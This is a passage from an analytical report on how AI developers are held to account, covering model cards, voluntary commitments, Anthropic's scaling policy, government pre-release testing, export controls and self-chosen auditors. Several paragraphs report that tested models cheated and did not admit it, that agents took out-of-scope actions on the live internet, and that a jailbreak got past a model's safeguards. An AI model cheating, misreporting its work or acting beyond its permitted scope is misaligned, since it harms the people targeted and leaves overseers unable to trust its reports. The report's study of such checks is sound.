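In a narrower audit, *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, examined the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and several other popular systems had no card. *Position* cautions that these companies may have safeguards they have not written about. Here too, a parent or regulator could not tell from the documents whether they do.

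### How a company can mislead without lying

Selective disclosure means publishing accurate information chosen in a way that misleads readers. Suppose a developer wants to report whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

The developer first chooses which test to run. It could put written questions to the model, which takes few resources, or run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. The trial comes closer to measuring what the public wants to know. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run one on the flagship models the institute assessed. One of the institute's reviewers also complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they choose which risks to examine.

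The developer decides which results to report. It might test the model several times, with different instructions and with its refusals switched off, but publish only the average. If it does not describe the method, a reader cannot tell whether the testers tried hard to bring out a dangerous ability or stopped at the first refusal.

Companies also choose when to disclose. A card published on launch day comes too late for anyone to object to the launch, and some companies have published theirs even later. Employees may have been using the model for weeks before launch. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Any danger in that period, such as a model tampering with the company's own code, would have arisen before the external testers had finished.

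Last, the developer compares the result with a threshold it set itself. If its safety framework requires stronger protections once a model gives amateurs "significant" help, the company also decides what counts as significant. The institute's reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative and that Meta does not disclose its own. The developer can then report that its model performed below the threshold for biological risk. Even if this is true, the reader still does not know whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

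All of this can happen without bad faith. Someone has to make these choices, and a careful team may make them well. But the people making them work for the company that wants to release the model, and a reader who sees only the published card cannot tell whether they chose carefully or chose what suited the company.

### The companies' side

Developers can answer that nobody else has the information. Outsiders would know far less about dangerous capabilities if companies published nothing. Asking companies to publish more also works. When Stanford's researchers first requested reports in 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

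Disclosing risks can also expose companies to criticism and lawsuits. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external testing related to internal use, and the institute's report then criticised it for testing too late. Companies that kept quiet gave the institute nothing so specific to criticise. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of playing down the danger in its long list of risks, and Carpenter mocked the filing as a new "Book of Revelations". The legal risk is greater. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death cases against AI companies, and a card that admits a weakness could help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it.

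Some secrecy protects the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since published details can help people who want to cause harm. For example, if a developer published the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards, attackers could use them.

These are good arguments against publishing everything, and they should make critics slower to punish the companies that publish most. They are weaker arguments for letting each company decide what to disclose. If publication is dangerous, the company can show the material in confidence to someone competent to judge it. The company's summary is also harder to rely on because only the company has the information.

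### Which conditions disclosure meets

Disclosure by itself meets none of the six conditions. A system card has no specific forum. The indexes come closest to providing one, since they involve questions to companies and published verdicts, but companies can ignore them. Four of the nine companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026, including xAI, which had answered in earlier years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, by the researchers behind the transparency index, reaches a similar conclusion about the duty to report. It says disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

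Companies usually assess their models against their own frameworks. Readers of a model card cannot inspect the evidence behind it, and a poor result has no consequence unless customers, investors or officials act on it.

Anthropic's prospectus meets more of the conditions than voluntary disclosures do because securities law required the company to file it, the SEC reviewed it, and investors who lose money can sue over false or misleading statements. But the SEC checks whether a company has described its risks properly, not whether its models are safe enough to release. A bystander injured by a known danger that Anthropic had concealed from investors would also have to sue under a different law.

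## Whether companies keep the promises they make to governments

Unlike a system card, which describes a model, a promise states in advance what a company will do, so outsiders can later compare its conduct with its words. A promise could supply one of the six conditions, a standard for judging the company, provided outsiders can tell whether the company kept it and the company cannot rewrite it at will.

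### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of promises on 21 July 2023. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists new security testing, protection for model weights, watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what each system can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text was three pages long, and the companies said they intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues came into force.

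In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the signatories had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording and assessed 16 companies on each, making 480 judgements in total. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff whose jobs require it.

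The researchers used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

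OpenAI, the top scorer, met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. The researchers found too little evidence that it had a programme to detect insider threats, reported its model's limitations and appropriate uses, gave its trust and safety teams enough power, or helped citizens understand the technology. Each indicator counts equally, so lacking an insider-threat programme lowers a company's score by the same 3.3 percentage points as failing to educate the public.

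The 16 companies scored an average of 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, with an average of 74%. The other ten companies averaged about 40%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
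| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for the commitment on model weights, but the detailed results in the conference version by Wang and colleagues give 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which receives full marks in the results table but is listed in the text among 11 companies that scored zero. This commitment had the lowest average on either figure.

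A zero means that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence, not that a company broke its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since the details would help a thief. The 17% therefore measures how much companies have shown of their security, and their actual security could be much better. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more.

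The high scores need the same caution. Watermarking averaged 92% largely because companies that make no sound or images got the points automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting capabilities, which they would do anyway to attract customers. Early signatories scored higher than later ones, and the researchers suspect that their business practices already fitted the commitments. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

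Some companies have also assessed themselves. Meta counted its published material about its models as information sharing, and Salesforce claimed credit for paying people who report security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. Nobody at the White House was responsible for checking such claims, because the commitments included no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

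The scores are for the end of 2024, and several of the companies have released many models since. An earlier check reached similar conclusions. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Later assessments have mostly covered the next set of promises.

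### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American developers. Four more companies joined later.

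The signatories went further in Seoul than they had at the White House. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. They would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

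Companies also promise in the text that they "are accountable for safely developing and deploying" their models. To that end, they commit to develop internal governance and assign roles and resources, so each company would be accountable to itself. Signatories further agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, which a company could do by stating that no outsider takes part.

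By March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose version was a draft. Six others had published none, including Mistral, Inflection and the three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

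The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 signatories on what they had published. Ten, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component, and six got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group judged every company's risk thresholds vague, but credited several companies with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

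The companies that missed the deadline faced no visible consequences. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had published no framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral objected to the whole assessment. It told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers can download its models and build in the controls they need, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe. That is a reasonable argument for open models, but Mistral had made the same promise in Seoul as the other signatories.

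Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The companies' safety frameworks have made this only partly possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem was that the wording was often too vague for anyone checking promises to predict what a company would do or to establish afterwards whether it had kept them.

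The Future of Life Institute found gaps on points the Seoul text covers directly. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, although it had promised "explicit processes" for that situation. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not tell which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But these findings concern the contents of the companies' documents, so readers who disagree with the institute's politics can check them.

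Even a company with a framework can be accused of breaking its promises. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it an experimental release, and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The critics had a strong practical argument, because people were using a powerful model before Google had published any account of its risks. But Google had a defence based on the wording of the commitments. The signatories promised public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, but the AGORA text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and has no rule for experimental releases. It also names nobody to settle disputes over what the commitments require.

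### How Anthropic changed its promise

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. The main example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first of its kind when published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Under the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those safeguards are not ready.

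On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this commitment, mainly because of competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, so the company gave up the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

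The announcement by Anthropic (2026) adds several reasons drawn from experience:

- The thresholds had turned out to be hard to read. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
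- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the governance researchers Williams and Freund, also reports the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

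The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the protections already in place, but protecting model weights from theft by the most capable states has become a recommendation. Anthropic will publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will still delay development in two situations: (1) it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or (2) every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation has arisen.

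According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some concluded that safety commitments from any developer are worthless. The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the policy change. One of the institute's reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies that once promised to release systems only with adequate safety measures were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

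Williams and Freund's criticism is milder and more specific. They argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have pushed governments to act, whereas calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying the model's release will not have the same effect. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation. They add that it could have made easier promises that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability.

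Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up with a more favourable view than they began with, because they thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep. The old promise was also weaker than it appeared. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. A footnote in the second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the many readers who took the commitment as binding.

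Anthropic may well be right that a solitary pause would achieve little. If so, the original promise was a poor one, but the critics' complaint about promises in general still applies. Outsiders could rely on the commitment only if Anthropic would keep it even when doing so hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped it under the most predictable pressure, competition from other developers.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The signatories had agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they published updates with their reasons, and Anthropic did publish its reasons, at length. This clause expressly covers the paragraph containing the promise to stop, so a signatory can apparently drop the strongest promise in the document and remain in compliance if it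 explains why. The text therefore favors Anthropic, although one could object that giving up the pause abandons the purpose of the commitment and not merely an approach to it.

Smaller changes attract less attention. According to the policy's change log, in March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its third level of safeguards, it widened the range of malicious employees that the level's security standard did not have to cover. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some were persuasive. It had earlier lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because, it said, the shorter one led teams to test often instead of well. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

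The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Such changes don't require the consent of anyone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Publishing the changes helps outsiders follow them, but a standard that a company can lower through its own procedure does not meet the third condition, even where the law requires the company to follow its own framework.

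### What makes a promise checkable

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, apply to the companies for which they make sense, and include a way for the public to verify them. The record since Seoul suggests that commitments should also have a deadline. Past promises have ranged from having most of these features to having almost none.

| Promise | Precise wording | Clear target | Date | Duty to show evidence |
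|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Partly | Yes | February 2025 | Yes, the framework itself |
| Do not develop or deploy a model above the risk threshold (Seoul) | No, each company sets its own threshold | Yes | None | Partly, with exceptions for secrecy |
| Protect children (White House) | No | No | None | None |
| Detect insider threats to model weights (White House) | Partly | No | None | None |
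| Publish a risk report every three to six months (Anthropic) | Mostly | Yes | Recurring | Yes, with redactions |

A precise commitment has to specify what counts as fulfilling it. "Protect children" could mean blocking abusive images, keeping young children off chatbots or funding a charity, and a company that does any one of these can say it has complied. The researchers' own disagreements came largely from such ambiguity. A precise version would name the measure and the evidence needed to show that the company had carried it out. For example, a company could commit to testing every image model before release for its ability to produce abusive material, and to publishing the results.

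The White House gave essentially the same text to companies with very different businesses. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights had little meaning for them. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. Under a literal reading, a company that never built such a model could have signed, done nothing and kept its word. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the text to compare new models with each company's own best model.

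When a promise has a deadline, outsiders know when they can criticize a company for breaking it. The Midas Project could publish its grades nine days after the Seoul deadline because by then a framework either existed or did not. By contrast, nobody can say on which day a company failed to empower its trust and safety team. Even with a deadline, a company can comply by doing little if the promise is vaguely worded, as IBM did when it summarized its existing practices.

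The biggest gap in the White House commitments was evidence of whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, stating what it did for each commitment and whether it would have done the same without the commitment. Anthropic already keeps a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions. Such a page makes compliance much easier to check, though the company still decides what to put on it.

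Companies can fairly object that detailed promises go out of date quickly, because the tests themselves become obsolete within months. Several people told Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. That objection is a reason to revise a promise, but it does not explain why the company alone should approve the revision. A government that had accepted the original promise could ask for a say in any change that weakens it.

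Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. The Seoul signatories agreed to share it with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The White House accord of 2026 relies partly on hired auditors instead.

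## Outside checks that companies agree to: government testers and hired auditors

Outside checks could provide someone to question a company, verify its answers and judge its conduct, which disclosures and promises mostly lack. Frontier developers have agreed to two kinds: testing by government scientists and audits by firms that the developers hire. The company being examined has a large say in the terms of both.

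### How government testing works

The developer decides whether government scientists see a model before its release. European Union law lets regulators evaluate models, but neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, CAISI, can make a company hand one over. In April 2024, about six months after leading developers backed pre-release testing at a summit at Bletchley Park, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute access to models before release.

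Access has improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both institutes several early versions of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, which helped the company strengthen the filters. The British institute also runs test attacks on the monitoring systems that developers use internally. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that customers cannot buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

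The developer also has a large say in when testers get the model. Early testing leaves time to fix the problems they find, but the results may not apply to the finished model. When testing happens late, the company already has a launch date and less room to make changes.

When a test goes badly, the developer decides what to do about it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the findings as helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the American agreements. Under these arrangements, a bad result can therefore delay a release only if the company agrees to the delay. Many companies would probably fix a serious flaw, since they gain little from launching a model that criminals can easily misuse, but the testers cannot require them to.

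### Who publishes the results

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a good deal about named models. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the evaluation had drawn interest from many other countries, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In July the institute published a study of cheating, in which a model reaches its goal by means its users did not intend or authorise. Every model tested tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. This is a particular problem for testers, because a model that cheats on a test may appear to have an ability it lacks.

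The AI Security Institute also reported on a test of its own that went wrong. In late July, its staff ran a set of cybersecurity tests 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took actions beyond the scope of the test, including some on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and said most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. It asked readers to interpret the results with caution.

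These publications are some evidence against the worry that a tester who depends on a company's goodwill will keep quiet about its products. The institute embarrassed itself and two of its most important partners, and went on testing. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because readers cannot compare the publications with whatever the institute chose not to publish.

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that US administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that open findings help the whole research field and asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

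CAISI still published some work. NIST's list of its later publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and guidance on testing methods. CAISI also assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with Britain's AI Security Institute. The list includes no new evaluation of an American model after June, although CAISI, under its former name, had published a joint pre-release test with the British institute. CAISI was still testing American models in June, but the public learned this from Anthropic, which wrote at the end of the month that CAISI's researchers agreed the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be a fair summary of the researchers' views, but readers had to rely on the account of the company whose product CAISI had tested.

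### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order on voluntary review on 2 June, more than a week after cancelling a stricter version that he said could have hurt American competitiveness. Some of those involved wanted to make testing mandatory. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks secured the voluntary design and a shorter, 30-day testing window.

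Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, government agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

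The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports often cite. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could offer two days and still comply. It could also offer nothing, because the order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. Because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model with dangerous biological capabilities might not be covered.

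The agencies met their 60-day deadline to design a detailed framework, but the White House declined to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

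Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day that the framework excluded open models, which anyone can download, but that officials said they were considering a change. Testing before release is more important for open models than for closed ones, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. One argument for excluding open models is that the government can test them after release without permission, as CAISI does with Chinese ones.

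In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the government's exact tests for cyberattack skills secret is easy to defend, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. This does not explain why the public is not allowed to know which officials conduct a review or what happens after a poor result.

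BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes cooperation from accountability and counts voluntary review under the order as cooperation. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for industry and recommends more of them, so it has an interest in the argument, but the distinction does not depend on that recommendation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises a separate doubt about the forum itself, arguing that the administration has undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks by gutting agencies and changing its mind on regulation.

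### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out creating a licence requirement, the administration imposed one on Anthropic. The company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted organisations, had fewer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone.

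Anthropic had taken part in the voluntary system. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. The government issued the directive after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way round the safeguards.

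Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that less capable models, including the company's own older ones, could find the same flaws. The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced version. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a nonprofit that often criticises developers, noted that Anthropic itself considered the version with fewer safeguards too risky for the public. If Fable's safeguards were easy to defeat, the government had a reason to worry. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the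 government has published neither its letter nor its evidence.

The legal basis was unusual too. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the department also broke with past practice by treating an AI model itself as a controlled item and use of a model over the internet as an export. The latter contradicted advice the department had given since 2009. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

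The government eased the controls on 26 June by allowing selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and lifted them four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Users also had more harmless requests refused.

The controls had little legal connection to the June order, which created a voluntary process and left departments' existing powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers. But the controls changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. On 26 June, the day the government eased them, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and released the model more widely on 9 July. Google reported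 later that month that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Anthropic promised expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research.

A company that had watched a competitor lose its main product for more than two weeks had good reason to agree to a polite request. On a loose reading, a company has a duty to do something if stopping would bring a loss that someone else controls. These companies may have had a duty in that sense after June. There was a forum, and its decision had an immediate and expensive consequence. But no company could look up the standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, or read the reasons for the decision. This is closer to what Grant and Keohane would call coercion than to accountability. It also gives companies a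 motive to stay on good terms with officials, which may or may not make their models safer. Just Security notes speculation that the administration had singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk in February.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wanted this done through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position is self-interested for a company in the middle of such a dispute, but it is also more demanding than anything in the June order and would give the government the kind of licensing power the order disclaims.

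### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September concerns checks that the companies arrange for themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both had joined the 2023 commitments and Microsoft lets CAISI test its models. No Chinese or European developer signed either. The document consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Its central sentence is that companies training and deploying frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino sets out:

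1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
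4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that fixes happen.

This is a sensible design for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. If engineers switch off a monitor to meet a deadline, the internal team may notice, and if that team answers to the same manager, the outside auditor may notice instead. Banks use similar layers of checks, but public supervisors also inspect banks and can punish them. The accord has no penalties or enforcer, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. If an auditor concluded that a signatory's controls had failed and the board committee disagreed, the accord would require nothing further.

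The accord uses "should" rather than the stronger "will", which the companies might have accepted, so a signatory can describe the four layers as an aim. The signatories read the document differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote, as Basu reported, that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. "Responsibility" is more accurate here than "accountability", since the companies undertook to watch over themselves. The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

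It originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies, with SpaceX attending as xAI's parent, met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines that Stan lists.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What the commitment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much authority it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must be finished |
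| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether anyone else learns what they conclude |

Like the Seoul deadline, the dates are a real improvement, at least if companies announce whom they have hired. But the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

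The task force is the closest thing the accord has to a forum. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members can ask the companies about their progress in person. Currently, a company that ignored their questions would break no rule. The task force adopted its charter in October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, so it could propose something stronger.

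### The trouble with choosing and paying your own auditor

An auditor hired by the company it examines is expected to serve the public as well, and their interests differ. The public wants to know about serious faults, and so does the company, up to a point, but the company would also like a clean report before a product launch or a share sale. Only the company can renew the contract. If an auditor reports that a developer's monitoring misses a third of dangerous behaviour, the developer can hire a more agreeable auditor next year, and other developers may hear that the first one is difficult.

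An auditor's dependence on the company that hires it can bias an audit even if nobody falsifies anything. The company and the auditor negotiate the scope of the work, so they can leave out a sensitive area. An auditor choosing between two defensible ways of measuring a risk has an incentive to pick the one that pleases the client, because that leads to more contracts. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or might like to.

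Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which shows that the arrangement can work. But financial auditors apply accounting standards that their clients did not write. In the United States, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and investors can sue auditors who miss a fraud. AI auditors under the accord have no such standards, inspections or liability to investors.

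The best evidence on how much the payment arrangement matters comes from an experiment in a different industry. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's environmental regulator.

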